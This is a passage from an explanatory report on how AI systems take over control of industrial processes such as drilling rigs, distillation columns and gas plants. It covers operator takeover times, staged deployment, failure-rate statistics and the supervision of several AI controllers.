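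The ISO/IEC specification also treats safety separately from success, so a system can fail at its task and be in a safe state, or meet its requirements and be in an unsafe one. The specification classes uncertain states as unsafe, which is demanding for a process with few sensors. In an "out of control state", the system cannot receive or carry out workable instructions, for instance because communications have failed. A stop button on the operator's screen is useless then, so the plant needs a local device that disconnects the AI when contact is lost. The specification also warns that some effects of a change of state are irreversible, particularly in manufacturing and material processing.

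Controllability in this sense is a technical prerequisite for human oversight, but a system can have it even when its operator has no realistic chance of intervening. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that the safety standard for cars instead defines controllability by the driver's timely reactions, so it assumes an attentive driver and cannot apply directly to highly automated cars. An operator supervising an AI may not be attentive either, but it is right to include time in the definition, as the car standard does. ISO/IEC asks only that a transfer of control ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, effort and complexity.

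For a plant, the condition is easy to state:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the process reaches its limit

On the vessel, the alarm sounds at 70 per cent and the automatic shutdown acts at 90. Suppose an operator needs nine minutes to respond: two to notice the alarm, four to find the cause and three to act, including the time the equipment takes to respond. With the outlet jammed shut and a normal feed, the operator has 20 minutes before shutdown. If a fault upstream also doubles the feed, the level rises by 2 points a minute and the operator has 10 minutes, which is just enough. At 4 points a minute, the operator has only five minutes, so the automatic shutdown must act instead.

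The company can't fix this by moving the alarm. To give the operator nine minutes at 4 points a minute, the alarm would have to sound at 54 per cent, which is inside the AI's normal range, so it would go off several times a day when nothing was wrong.

If an operator has 10 minutes to respond and takes nine on average, about three responses in ten will still come too late, assuming response times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two minutes. To keep late responses to one in 100, the operator would need to average just over five minutes. At the Toledo refinery, seven minutes passed before an operator even radioed the staff outside. Automation bias can make operators slower to notice a fault, and loss of skill can make them slower to correct it.

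In Maritimt's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren lists time, authority and situational awareness as requirements for human control, which she says is "not just a symbolic emergency button". Formal authority may not be enough, since operators at ENEOS Materials hesitated to stop an AI they were entitled to stop.

### Handing a well back to the driller

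Drilling is a hard test of human oversight because most real-time measurements come from the top of the well. Only sparse data reach the driller from the bottom, which may be kilometres away. In 2026 the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), which regulates offshore safety, published an account of how NORCE approaches the problem, with explanations from the researcher Rodica Mihai.

Autonomous drilling is now being done outside the laboratory. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian drilling research centre, reports that NORCE's team has drilled 500 metres autonomously with a full-scale rig. World Oil's *Halliburton, Eni achieve industry-first closed-loop rig automation in deepwater Indonesia* (July 2026) describes an exploration well where closed-loop automation ran the rig together with a system that manages well pressure. Halliburton and Eni say this improved drilling efficiency by more than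 15 per cent.

NORCE's 2021 design keeps the driller as a fallback "pilot" for cases that the system cannot resolve, and it assumes that this pilot's awareness may be very low at the moment of takeover. It therefore has three layers of protection:

1. Safe operating envelopes limit every command to the machines, including the pump limits described above.
2. If a reading becomes abnormal, the software first contains the problem and then tries to cure it. When the torque on the pipe is too high, for example, it stops the rotation, unwinds the pipe and lifts the bit off the bottom. It then moves the pipe up and down without rotating it, and if that goes smoothly it restarts the rotation in steps.
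3. If the recovery fails, or if equipment or communications break down, Safe Mode Management takes over. One module has been tracking the state of the process and what the rig was doing at the time. A second module uses this to choose the actions that suit the situation.

Safe Mode Management brings the rig to a temporary safe state, in which conditions in the well should not immediately get worse. The driller can then work out what happened before taking manual control. According to Mihai, this avoids both an abrupt shutdown and leaving everything to the operator.

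Holding the well in a safe state gives the driller more time to take over. If a fault would reach a dangerous limit in four minutes and the driller needs nine, even a vigilant driller will be too late. If the software can hold the well in a safe state for 15 minutes, the driller has a fair chance. The safe state is temporary, because the mud continues to gel while the pumps are off and newly drilled rock may become unstable if left unprotected for too long. The driller therefore needs to see both what caused the safe state and how long it is likely to last.

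*Drilling Automation*, a conference programme, credits the method to engineers from NORCE, the equipment maker National Oilwell Varco and the software firm Sekal. NORCE tested its 2021 decision-making system in a virtual rig, and the 500 metres show that autonomous drilling can work on a real one. Neither result measures how well a surprised driller takes over. More broadly, DNV (2024), which certifies ships and offshore equipment, noted that there was little human-factors research on AI in time-critical systems.

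### What the driller needs to know

According to Mihai, the information people need depends on their role. People who run the operation need to know what the system is doing and how uncertain its estimates are, while those in more supervisory roles need to understand its limitations. Both need limited information, because too much makes the situation harder to follow. NORCE illustrates the risks with three imagined cases. In one, an autonomous system acts on uncertain data and the driller has too little insight to intervene in time. In another, an AI controls well pressure, and its supervisor loses track of it because the basis for its decisions is not visible. In the third, users of a planning tool built on a language model miss its errors because they don't understand its limitations.

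Havtil's audits suggest that the first two are realistic. On the drilling rig Askepott, crews were expected to monitor an automated drilling control system and step in when needed. Havtil found that in a number of cases the system did not present information in a way that let them do this effectively. It recorded seven breaches of the regulations, on matters such as screen design, alarms and risk assessment. In another audit, of the oil company Equinor and the rig owner Transocean, Havtil found deficiencies in competence, procedures and alarm management. It also thought the companies had not properly updated their analyses after software updates, which can change what a driller faces when taking over.

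Taking back control of a drilling rig is difficult partly because several suppliers equip it. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports on interviews with 27 professionals about two automated drilling projects. In one example, the screens in the driller's cabin came from one supplier, the automated process control from a second and the robots from a third, each with its own logic and design. Interviewees said that this caused confusion, especially when alarms sounded. Some systems also switched themselves off when they reached their operating limits, which left the operator to decide what to do next with a poor grasp of the situation. Safe Mode Management is meant to replace this kind of handover.

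Systems from different suppliers can also disagree about the well itself. Suppose one estimates the pressure at 520 bar with a standard deviation of 4, and another estimates it at 532 with a standard deviation of 3. If their errors are independent, the difference between the estimates should have a standard deviation of 5 bar, so a gap of 12 is suspicious. Mihai raises the problem of detecting such disagreements automatically. Software could do this, but only if both suppliers share their estimates and uncertainties. Holen and colleagues found that developers may have little interest in cooperating because their systems are proprietary. One of the two projects avoided much of the problem by trying to use a single supplier.

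The driller is also busy with other work. An expert quoted by the industry journal JPT describes a "hybrid mode" in which the driller still does manual tasks while working out when the automation needs help. In *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe* (2024), Teigen and Dørum, who both work for Havtil, apply Bainbridge's point about leftover tasks to drilling. They write that the tasks automation leaves to people do not keep anyone ready to take control at any moment.

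Training could help, but it was a low priority in the two projects. Some suppliers' staff told Holen and colleagues that nobody would need training once the robots had arrived, and crew rotations sometimes put untrained people offshore. One supplier, however, built a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking manual control of the robots.

### What investigated incidents show

Public investigations of a failed handover from an AI to a driller are hard to find, perhaps partly because reporting is weak. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations*, by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, examines how companies detect, register and report such incidents, as a basis for proposing a more systematic approach. Two accidents that did not involve AI are still relevant to how people take control of a well.

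On 23 September 2025, gas and fluids escaped from a well that the rig Deepsea Bollsta was plugging at Norway's Troll field. According to JOIFF's *Equinor completes investigation into Deepsea Bollsta well control incident*, gas detectors automatically disconnected possible ignition sources at once. The crew activated a diverter, which led the flow away from the rig. They also activated the blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves on top of the well, which sealed the well after 71 seconds. Nobody can diagnose an unfamiliar fault and choose a remedy in that time. The response worked because a machine handled the most urgent step and the crew already had a procedure for the rest.

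The trade magazine Offshore reports that Havtil's investigation into the causes found missing well barriers during the cutting operation, use of technology not qualified for assessing barriers, failure to use pressure data, and poorly maintained pressure gauges. The crew could intervene quickly, but better use of the instruments might have made intervention unnecessary.

A crew with full manual control can evidently still fail to use it in time, as happened before the 2010 blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. Holen and colleagues cite research that found poor situational awareness contributed to the blowout, because drilling staff did not understand critical signals or the pressure tests they had carried out beforehand.

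### When the AI may come back

Newer research concentrates on interventions that leave the AI available. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervenability" for a system's capacity to let people change its behaviour temporarily, through controls designed for that purpose. Such an intervention lies between an emergency stop and letting the system run on. Unlike reconfiguring the AI, it ends after a set time or event, and the system returns to its normal behaviour. If operators lower the vessel's level by hand before every evening surge, Herrmann would advise them to change the AI's goal permanently instead. He therefore wants plants to log interventions and the reasons for them.

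Herrmann ranks interventions by mental effort. Pausing the AI is the easiest. Next come taking over detailed control, changing a threshold, and changing a threshold to see what happens. The hardest are changes that take effect only in the future and changes that affect several AI systems at once. The ranking supplements ISO/IEC's specification, under which a system may be controllable even if its controls are too demanding for a tired operator. But Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it. The order would also change in an emergency, when taking over a valve by hand could be the most demanding task.

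The hardest design choice is how the AI resumes control. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway junctions, where merging cars set it off, and then forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has. In the Australian mine described earlier, however, driverless trucks resumed by themselves just as two operators were about to climb aboard. The patent *Automated drilling controller including safety logic* instead describes a switch that disconnects the algorithms from the rig when communication fails or the driller gives the instruction, and only a person can reconnect them.

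The better approach depends on where the danger lies. A lorry is more dangerous while its braking assistant is off, and the driver may forget to turn it back on, so an automatic return makes sense. A truck or drill that starts moving while people are next to it can kill them, so a person should have to confirm that everyone is clear first. The vessel's fallback can run safely for days using some extra steam, so an automatic return would have little benefit.

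Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of the kind he describes, and that laboratory tests are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can anticipate. Companies could still test part of the idea at a site like the one where drilling crews practise manual takeover. Trainers there could plant faults, as suggested earlier, and time each crew from the first sign of trouble until the process is stable under manual control. The measured time would replace the nine minutes assumed in the vessel example.

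## How an AI system moves from giving advice to direct control

Before a company lets an AI system move a valve, it should know how quickly its operators can take over. It also needs evidence about the AI itself, much of which it can collect while the AI has little or no authority. Google used its cooling AI to recommend actions before giving it direct control. Ford, writing for Honeywell, likewise wants AI to start by supporting decisions operators already make, and to gain responsibility as its track record grows.

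For the vessel in the earlier examples, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the AI does | What should permit the next stage | What should reverse the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Learns by trial and error on a model of the vessel | It keeps to its limits in surges and faults that it did not meet in training | The model turns out not to match the plant |
| Replay | Receives old readings and makes requests that nobody carries out | Experienced operators find its requests sound, especially in past upsets | It makes dangerous requests that nobody can explain |
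| Shadow running | Receives live readings, while operators still control the valve | It runs for weeks without crashing or losing data | Its requests get worse on live readings |
| Advisory mode | Recommends settings, which operators enter | Results are good, and engineers have examined every rejected recommendation | Operators reject more advice, or accept it unread |
| Limited closed loop | Moves the valve within a narrow range, with extra staff present | It causes no breach, and every shift has practised taking over | It causes a breach, or a takeover comes too late |
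| Routine use | Moves the valve on all shifts | (Last stage; regular reviews continue) | The company changes the pump, the feedstock or the AI model, or takeovers become more frequent |

The criteria are suggestions. Ford wants companies to prove performance step by step but gives no pass marks, so each plant would have to choose its own.

### What each stage can show

An AI can make thousands of mistakes in a simulator without causing a spill, but it learns to control the simulated plant rather than the real one. For example, the simulated valve might move smoothly, while the real valve sticks until the pressure on it builds up and then jumps. An AI that has learned to make many tiny adjustments will do well in the simulator but control the real vessel badly.

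Replay tests the AI on recorded events, which its requests cannot change. Suppose the level in a vessel was 52 per cent, the feed was 62 cubic metres an hour and the operator set the outflow to 66. Half an hour later the level was 50 per cent. The AI would have set the outflow to 60, which would have raised the level to 53, but the replay gives it the recorded 50 per cent for its next decision. Engineers can therefore judge each request separately, but they can't see how a series of requests would have changed the level.

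Shadow running has the same gap because the operators still control the valve. It does test things that old records cannot, such as whether readings arrive on time and whether the software can run for a month without restarting.

In advisory mode, the AI's decisions affect the process for the first time, but only when an operator accepts them. Suppose operators accept 95 of every 100 recommendations, with good results, and reject five, two of which would have caused trouble. The record then contains no bad outcomes, but in closed loop, with a decision every five minutes, the same AI would cause trouble almost six times a day. Engineers should therefore examine the rejected recommendations, for example by trying them in the simulator, before they connect the AI to the valve.

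How many stages the AI should go back after a problem depends on the cause. If a sensor failed, the company can repair it and resume. If the AI misjudged a situation, it should return to the simulator. It should also return there if the plant gets a new pump. Managers may resist because the plant loses the AI's savings in the meantime. It would help to agree before the trial on when the AI should go back, because nobody will have good results to defend yet.

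### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The automation supplier Yokogawa and its customer have described one such progression at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The chemical company JSR owned the plant until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with staff interviews, a distillation column there separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Two valves had to keep the liquid level steady while using as little steam as possible. Changes in the weather disturbed the column so much that neither the distributed control system nor advanced control could manage the valves, so operators worked them by hand.

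The AI that replaced them uses reinforcement learning. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. "Factorial" refers to how it splits up a decision. If each valve has ten possible settings, two valves have 100 combinations, but ten valves have ten billion. The algorithm treats the valves as separate factors, so it has only 100 settings to evaluate for ten valves. The "kernel" part estimates how good an action is from what the AI has already tried in similar situations. The algorithm also limits how much the strategy may change in each round of learning, which keeps one misleading result from overturning it.

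Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, says the key is the design of the reward function, the formula that scores each action. The companies have not published theirs, but a simple version for the column could subtract two penalties:

score = −(level − target)² − *w* × steam

Here *w* is the penalty for each tonne of steam an hour. The AI breaks even if it saves a tonne an hour by letting the level go 1 percentage point off target when *w* is 1, or 5 points when *w* is 25. If the engineers set *w* too high, the AI will learn to save steam at the expense of the product, and more training will not correct this.

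Yokogawa (2022) and the customer story together give this sequence:

1. From August 2020, the project team built a simulator from the plant's design information, and the AI learned on it.
2. The team tried the AI on past operating data. They asked whether its control was stable and what it did when problems occurred.
3. They repeated the check with live data, and operators entered the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves. The team also asked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the AI's instructions.
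4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set both valves directly for 35 days, or 840 hours.

ACHEMA's description of an AI that developed its strategy from operating data seems imprecise, because the strategy came from the simulator and the team used operating data to check and refine it.

Yokogawa says that during the 35 days, operators had to do little more than monitor the AI, and the product was good enough to ship. The plant's version of the AI works within plus or minus 5 per cent of the target level. Staff hope to narrow this to about 2 per cent, which they expect to reduce the operators' workload further.

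### The telephone calls

During the run, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The operators could stop the AI but evidently weren't sure they were allowed to. They may also have been reluctant to spoil a run meant to be continuous. Asking permission can also delay the response too long, as a two-minute call would have done in the earlier example of a doubled feed, where the operator had one minute to spare. Before a trial, managers should tell every shift that anyone may stop the AI without asking, and that nobody will complain about an unnecessary stop.

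An unfamiliar valve movement could be a better strategy or a mistake, and operators can't tell which by comparing it with what they would have done. Staff at Yokkaichi say that operators now feel comfortable and that people can learn new techniques by watching the AI. Feeling comfortable is reasonable after a long good record, but operators would also feel that way if they had stopped checking the AI's decisions.

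One interviewee had no worries about the trial because the plant has safety instruments and staff could always stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, however, normal operation meant an experienced person working by hand. Yokogawa rightly counts the end of that manual work as a benefit, but it also brings the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about, and staff would need that skill if they had to stop the AI.

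### The steam saving and formal adoption

The companies report that the AI cut steam use by 40 per cent compared with manual control. The AI uses as much waste heat as possible, so it is plausible that the column needs much less steam. But according to a footnote in Yokogawa (2023), the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of all the steam the column used, the total saving would be 10 per cent. The companies also don't explain how they allowed for differences in weather or production. Switching between the AI and the old controller day by day, as Luo and colleagues did, would have given a more convincing figure.

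ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023, after almost a year of use. By then it had run through winter and summer, when outdoor temperatures differed by about 40°C, and the companies reported that "No problems were observed".

According to the 2023 announcement, the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but according to the customer story, a new and more stable version took over after such a shutdown in April 2022. Yokogawa may have improved a model that would still have worked, or the accounts may refer to different shutdowns. But if the model changed, the 840 hours show only how the old version performed, and the new one has to be judged on its own record. Staff are developing another model and plan to return to the current one if the replacement doesn't work, which is a sensible way to handle later changes.

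### From a project to a standard function

On 17 November 2026, Yokogawa announced that AI functions would be a standard part of CENTUM, its distributed control system, from version R7.02, which went on sale two days later. The AI reportedly runs as a block inside the field controller, the computer that executes the plant's ordinary loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens like any other loop. These details come from Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary that AI agents wrote and the site published without prior human review.

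If the AI appears on the operators' display as an ordinary control loop, they will find it easy to take over, because they switch ordinary loops to manual all the time. But the familiar display could mislead them, because the AI's next move is harder to predict than an ordinary loop's. A fallback that runs in the same controller as the AI could also fail with it.

The change may matter more for the stages before direct control. At Yokkaichi, the two companies prepared for about 17 months before the AI took over the valves, with weekly online meetings and daily comments on the data. A customer that gets AI control as part of a system it already owns still needs a simulator, a trained model and a careful test. According to Le Fil IA, the operating company itself evaluates the model before putting it into service. A good production team will do this well, but a company in a hurry can skip a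 stage more easily than when every installation was a joint project.

The third step of Yokogawa's roadmap is a system that would try to return the plant to a steady state by itself, even in unforeseen situations. No publication about the Yokkaichi trial reports a test of that ability.

### What 840 hours can prove

One of the plant's staff said the AI was 100 per cent reliable. The trial is good evidence that the AI can hold the level and make acceptable product in ordinary conditions, because it had to do so continuously for five weeks. It is much weaker evidence about rare failures, even if none occurred during the trial.

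Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is then

e^(−λ*T*)

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the rate λ at which a run of *T* hours would have no failures only 5 per cent of the time. At that rate λ*T* is about 3, so the bound is about 3/*T*. For 840 hours it is 3/840, or about one failure in 280 hours.

From the run alone, nobody can rule out an average of one failure every 12 days, though the AI may fail less often. An AI that failed once every 35 days on average would get through a 35-day trial without a failure 37 per cent of the time.

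| Hours without a failure | Calendar time | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 840 | 35 days | One in 280 hours |
| 8,000 | 11 months | One in 2,700 hours |
| 40,000 | 4.6 years | One in 13,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 34 years | One in 100,000 hours |

The second row is roughly the length of the field test before formal adoption. The third is the operating time the plant would have by now if the AI had run without a failure or a break since April 2022 and every version counted as the same AI. The last row is the lowest failure rate that the IEC standard lets engineers assume for an ordinary control system. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement from 34 years to about 54.

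Hours of operation also provide less evidence when conditions are similar throughout. The 35-day run took place in winter, with rain and snow, so it could not reveal a weakness that appears only in hot weather. The following summer was more informative than another 840 winter hours would have been.

If an operator stops the AI, nobody learns whether it was about to fail. Yokogawa describes the 35 days as continuous, so the operators apparently left it running. If they had stopped it three times, a cautious analyst would count all three stops as failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise to about one in 110 hours. Companies that report a trial without failures should also report every stop and the reason for it.

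Engineers can approve a conventional level controller without running it for 34 years because they can read and analyse its rule and have decades of experience with thousands of similar controllers. An AI model trained for one column has no such history. If 1,000 plants used Yokogawa's AI, they would accumulate 300,000 operating hours in less than two weeks, but each plant would have a different model. Engineers could learn a good deal about the shared software from the combined record, but much less about whether the strategy at any one plant is sound.

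### Why the safety case rests on independent protection

A company can't wait 34 years, so it has to show that the plant stays safe when the AI fails. In the Yokkaichi trial, the AI worked alongside the plant's existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met, and its emergency shutdown equipment. The companies had also planned what staff would do if the AI malfunctioned.

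Separate protection greatly reduces the amount of testing the company needs. Staff can trigger a shutdown on purpose, and by the same arithmetic, about 300 successful tests in a row support a failure chance below 1 in 100. Suppose the AI on the vessel has also run for 8,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so its worst plausible failure rate is one in 2,700 hours. If the AI and the shutdown fail independently, the vessel overflows at most about once in 270,000 hours, or 30 years. The company would need about 800,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 90 years, to show this by running the AI without a shutdown.

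Once in 30 years is still far too often for a serious accident. A second independent layer, equally reliable, would reduce that to about once in 3,000 years. The tests also have to resemble real use. Opening and closing a new valve 300 times in an afternoon reveals little about a valve that has sat still for two years. The multiplication is also not valid if the AI and the shutdown share a sensor, as in the earlier example.

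Yokogawa concluded in its 2022 release that the test "confirmed that reinforcement learning AI can be safely applied in an actual plant". That is a fair conclusion about the AI together with the interlocks, the shutdown equipment and the people on duty, but 840 hours of testing would not support it for the AI alone.

### Advice at Evonik Oxeno

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses an AI system called COMPAS that only advises. According to a November 2026 article in the magazine of its parent company, Evonik, COMPAS is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. One application is the production of 1-butene, a chemical raw material that takes a lot of energy to separate from similar molecules.

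The developers started with a conventional simulation based on physics and laboratory data and checked it against the real plant. They then simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained AI models on the results. A simulation that would take hours now takes a fraction of a second, and the models cover conditions that the plant's own records do not. COMPAS uses current process data to recommend an efficient way to run the plant. The operator sees the recommendation on a dashboard and makes the final decision.

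Evonik reports in its company magazine that steam use per unit of output fell by about 6 per cent in the first applications and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. The article doesn't explain why emissions fell more than steam use. These results are self-reported, as are those from Yokogawa and its customer. The 6 per cent is not comparable with Yokkaichi's 40 per cent, which covers only the steam used to hold the level.

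Even so, Evonik Oxeno seems to have made a worthwhile saving without giving the AI control of the valves. Advice probably suits this job because the best operating point changes slowly enough for a person to follow. An operator can easily consider four recommendations in an eight-hour shift, but one a minute would mean 480. Google's operators found that carrying out their AI's advice took too much effort, and the valves at Yokkaichi also needed frequent attention. When decisions come this often, advisory mode is a useful way to test the AI but tires operators if it is permanent.

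Keeping a person in charge of the decision doesn't remove the risk of bad advice. Plants like these often run with a margin to make sure the product meets its specification, and COMPAS saves energy partly by finding how much of that margin they need. If its model is wrong, an operator who follows the recommendation may make product the company can't sell. Engineers can check for this in the laboratory before anyone considers connecting the system to the valves.

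### Action at Borouge

In the pilot mentioned earlier, at Borouge's petrochemical site in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, Honeywell's AI agent corrected abnormal situations itself, which Ford describes as closed-loop operation. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Honeywell introduced a product intended to run control rooms autonomously for Borouge. Ford doesn't name the product used in the pilot, so it is unclear how closely the pilot and the new product are connected.

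Ford's account comes from the supplier and contains no results. It omits the number of abnormal situations, the length of the trial and the number of wrong or interrupted corrections. Borouge wants AI and digitalisation to generate $100 million in value across its operations, according to TradeArabia's *Borouge targets $100m in AI-driven value generation by 2027* (2026). That figure is a goal for the whole company, so it isn't evidence of how well the agent performed.

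Ford places the pilot at the end of a progression that starts with systems that only inform operators. One of these, at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, predicted possible alarms up to ten minutes ahead. A record of such predictions would help to show that an AI can recognise trouble, but choosing the right remedy is a separate skill. It needs its own period of advice, in which operators judge each proposed correction before they carry it out.

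The agent at Ruwais also has a harder job than the AI at Yokkaichi. A company can limit an AI that controls a level to steady operation and have a person take over when something unusual happens. An agent that corrects abnormal situations has to work when the process is least familiar, so hours of quiet operation are poor evidence of its ability, and the number of abnormal situations it has handled would be more useful. If it had corrected 20 without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate would still be about one in seven. Bringing that bound below one in 100 would take about 300 successes in a row. A well-run plant should take years to produce that many serious upsets, so Honeywell and Borouge would have to rely heavily on simulated upsets and show that they resemble real ones.

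## How oversight changes as AI systems decide more

A company that trusts one AI system with a valve will probably want to add others. Suppose a plant has 20 AI controllers, each making a decision every five minutes. Together they make 5,760 decisions a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take 48 hours, so two people would have to review decisions around the clock.

A single reviewer would fall behind at once, because every five minutes brings ten minutes of work. After an hour, the next request in the queue would be half an hour old. The reviewer could keep up by spending 15 seconds on each request, but that is barely enough time to read the numbers. The reviewer would soon be approving requests out of habit.

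Even a reviewer with plenty of time could miss problems in how decisions combine. Suppose 20 controllers each heat a column with steam from the same boiler, which can supply 6 more tonnes an hour. Each controller may raise its steam flow by up to 0.5 tonnes an hour at a time. On a cold evening, all 20 request the full increase. Each request is sensible for its own column, so the reviewer approves them all. Together they draw 10 more tonnes an hour, which is more than the boiler can supply, and steam pressure falls across the plant.

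Software companies have a similar bottleneck. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners about generative AI in software engineering, and cites research showing that AI produces work faster than people can review it. But a code change, unlike a distillation column, can usually wait for its reviewer.

### From approval to audit

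If people can't approve every decision, they can still decide what the AI is allowed to do and check some of the results. For the 20 controllers, a working day might look like this:

| Task | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | Review one controller's boundary with its operators | 1 hour |
| Watching exceptions | Check 17 alerts, at 15 minutes each | 4¼ hours |
| Auditing samples | Study 60 past decisions, at 3 minutes each | 3 hours |
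| Reviewing changes | Compare one retrained model with its predecessor | 2 hours |
| Testing the fallback | Run one column without its AI | 1 hour |

The total is about 11 hours instead of 48. Most of these amounts are guesses, and the alerts are the most likely to become unmanageable. The monitor in the earlier example, which flagged 2 per cent of sound decisions, produced six alerts a day for one AI. For 20 AIs it would produce about 120, which would take 30 hours to check. The estimate of 17 alerts a day assumes that 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong, as in that example, and that a better monitor flags only 0.2 per cent of sound decisions. Of those 17 alerts, 11 or 12 would be false and five or six real.

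An auditor can spend six times as long on a decision as the reviewer did, and knows what happened afterwards, but sees only one decision in 96. If 1 in 100 decisions is wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 45 per cent chance of including at least one error. If 1 in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is 6 per cent, and even 30 daily samples together have about a one in six chance of including no errors. Random samples are therefore good for finding common faults, such as a controller that wastes a little steam all day, but poor for finding rare ones. The company should deliberately take part of the sample from decisions made near a limit or soon after a model change. The rest should stay random, because some faults will occur where nobody expects them.

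An audit also happens after the decision, so it can't prevent a wrong one. It can replace approval only if the limits, the fallback and the safety system limit the harm from a wrong decision until someone finds it, so the fallback needs regular tests. One test each working day covers all 20 controllers about once a month. If operators run the column by hand for part of each one-hour test, they also keep some of the skill they would otherwise lose.

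### Several agents at Fadhili

Several AI agents share control of the solvent wash at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa announced their commissioning on 28 October 2025. In the wash, an amine solution flows down a column against the rising raw gas and absorbs its acid gases. Steam then drives the acid gases out of the amine in a second column, and pumps return the amine to the first. According to ACHEMA, the agents continuously adjust the temperature, amine concentration and circulation rates as the raw gas changes.

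These variables affect one another. Faster circulation cleans the gas better but takes more steam and pumping power. A stronger amine solution absorbs more per litre, so it can circulate more slowly, but it tends to be more corrosive. Agents that didn't coordinate could easily interfere with each other, for example if one slowed the circulation to save steam while another diluted the amine to protect the equipment.

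Besides the savings in amine, steam and electricity, ACHEMA lists greater process stability and "significantly fewer manual interventions". That phrase, the most ACHEMA says about supervision at the plant, implies that operators still watch the unit and sometimes step in. ACHEMA doesn't say how often they do so, how many operators are on duty, what limits each agent has or how the agents coordinate. Fewer interventions are a good sign if the agents make fewer mistakes, but they could also mean that operators have stopped looking for mistakes. An audit that counted the mistakes operators let pass could show which is true.

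### From order to logistics at Dormagen

AI has run a polyester line at Covestro's site in Dormagen, Germany, since June 2024. According to ACHEMA, it manages the whole workflow, from accepting orders through production planning and manufacturing to logistics. It combines plant data with information from the company's production and business software.

Covestro's own descriptions of the AI's role are narrower, and neither mentions accepting orders. According to the company's annual report for 2024, the AI takes over "once planning has been completed" and runs everything from making the batches to supplying the finished products. In the report for 2025, the AI's role starts at production planning. Covestro may have widened the role in between, or worded one of the reports loosely.

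Planning errors are hard to see on a control screen, so it matters whether a person or the AI does the planning. Suppose the AI schedules a pale resin straight after a dark one to save a cleaning step. Every temperature and pressure stays within its limits, and the mistake shows up only when the laboratory or a customer finds discoloured product. A person who completes the plan may catch the error. If the AI completes it, people must set limits on the plan as well as on the equipment, such as a list of products that may not follow one another.

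Covestro calls the line fully autonomous but does not describe how people supervise it or what happens when equipment fails. The company says in *AI Transformation Delivers Measurable Impact* that it has begun pilot projects at seven sites using what it learned from the line. At Leverkusen in Germany and Santa Margarida in Spain, an AI application only proposes the best course of action, according to the 2024 report.

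### Controllers that each obey their limits

The boiler ran short of steam because nobody had limited the total. Engineers could allow each of the 20 controllers an increase of 0.3 tonnes an hour, which adds up to the 6 tonnes available. That limit is safe, but it leaves most of the available steam unused on a day when only four columns need more. A coordinating program that shares out the 6 tonnes would do better, although it could also fail.

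Controllers can also interfere with each other through feedback. Suppose two of them influence the same temperature, which is 1 °C too high. Each makes a change large enough to remove the whole error, so the temperature ends up 1 °C too low. In the next round, both correct the new error, and the temperature returns to 1 °C too high. With a third such controller, the error doubles in size and changes sign every round, going from 1 to −2 to 4 to −8 °C.

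In general, if *n* controllers each correct a fraction *f* of the error at the same moment, every round multiplies the error by

1 − *nf*

The error dies away only if *nf* is between 0 and 2. A single controller with *f* = 1 is ideal and would pass any test that the company ran on it alone, but three of them together are unstable. Limiting each controller's moves would keep the swings from growing indefinitely but wouldn't stop them. The usual remedies are to assign each variable to only one controller or to make some controllers much slower than others.

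Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, describe a similar danger in critical infrastructure. When systems depend closely on one another, a small disturbance can spread and grow until a whole network fails, and failures in electricity and communications spread especially far. They base this on the literature on accidents, not on new measurements, but the arithmetic above supports the same conclusion. A company that has approved 20 controllers separately still has to test them together, on a simulator that includes the shared boiler, and repeat the test when it adds another.

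### Drift and retraining

A company approves a particular AI model for a plant in a particular condition, but both the model and the plant can change. Heat exchangers get dirty, catalysts age and valves wear, so the model's predictions gradually become less accurate, which engineers call model drift.

In the earlier vessel example, the AI predicted a peak level of 53.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which gave about a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding the limit of 55. If a worn outlet valve makes the true peak half a point higher than predicted, the chance rises to about 1 in 18. If the error grows to a full point, the chance is more than 1 in 4. The operator's screen may still show the old standard deviation, because the AI calculated it from data recorded before the valve wore out.

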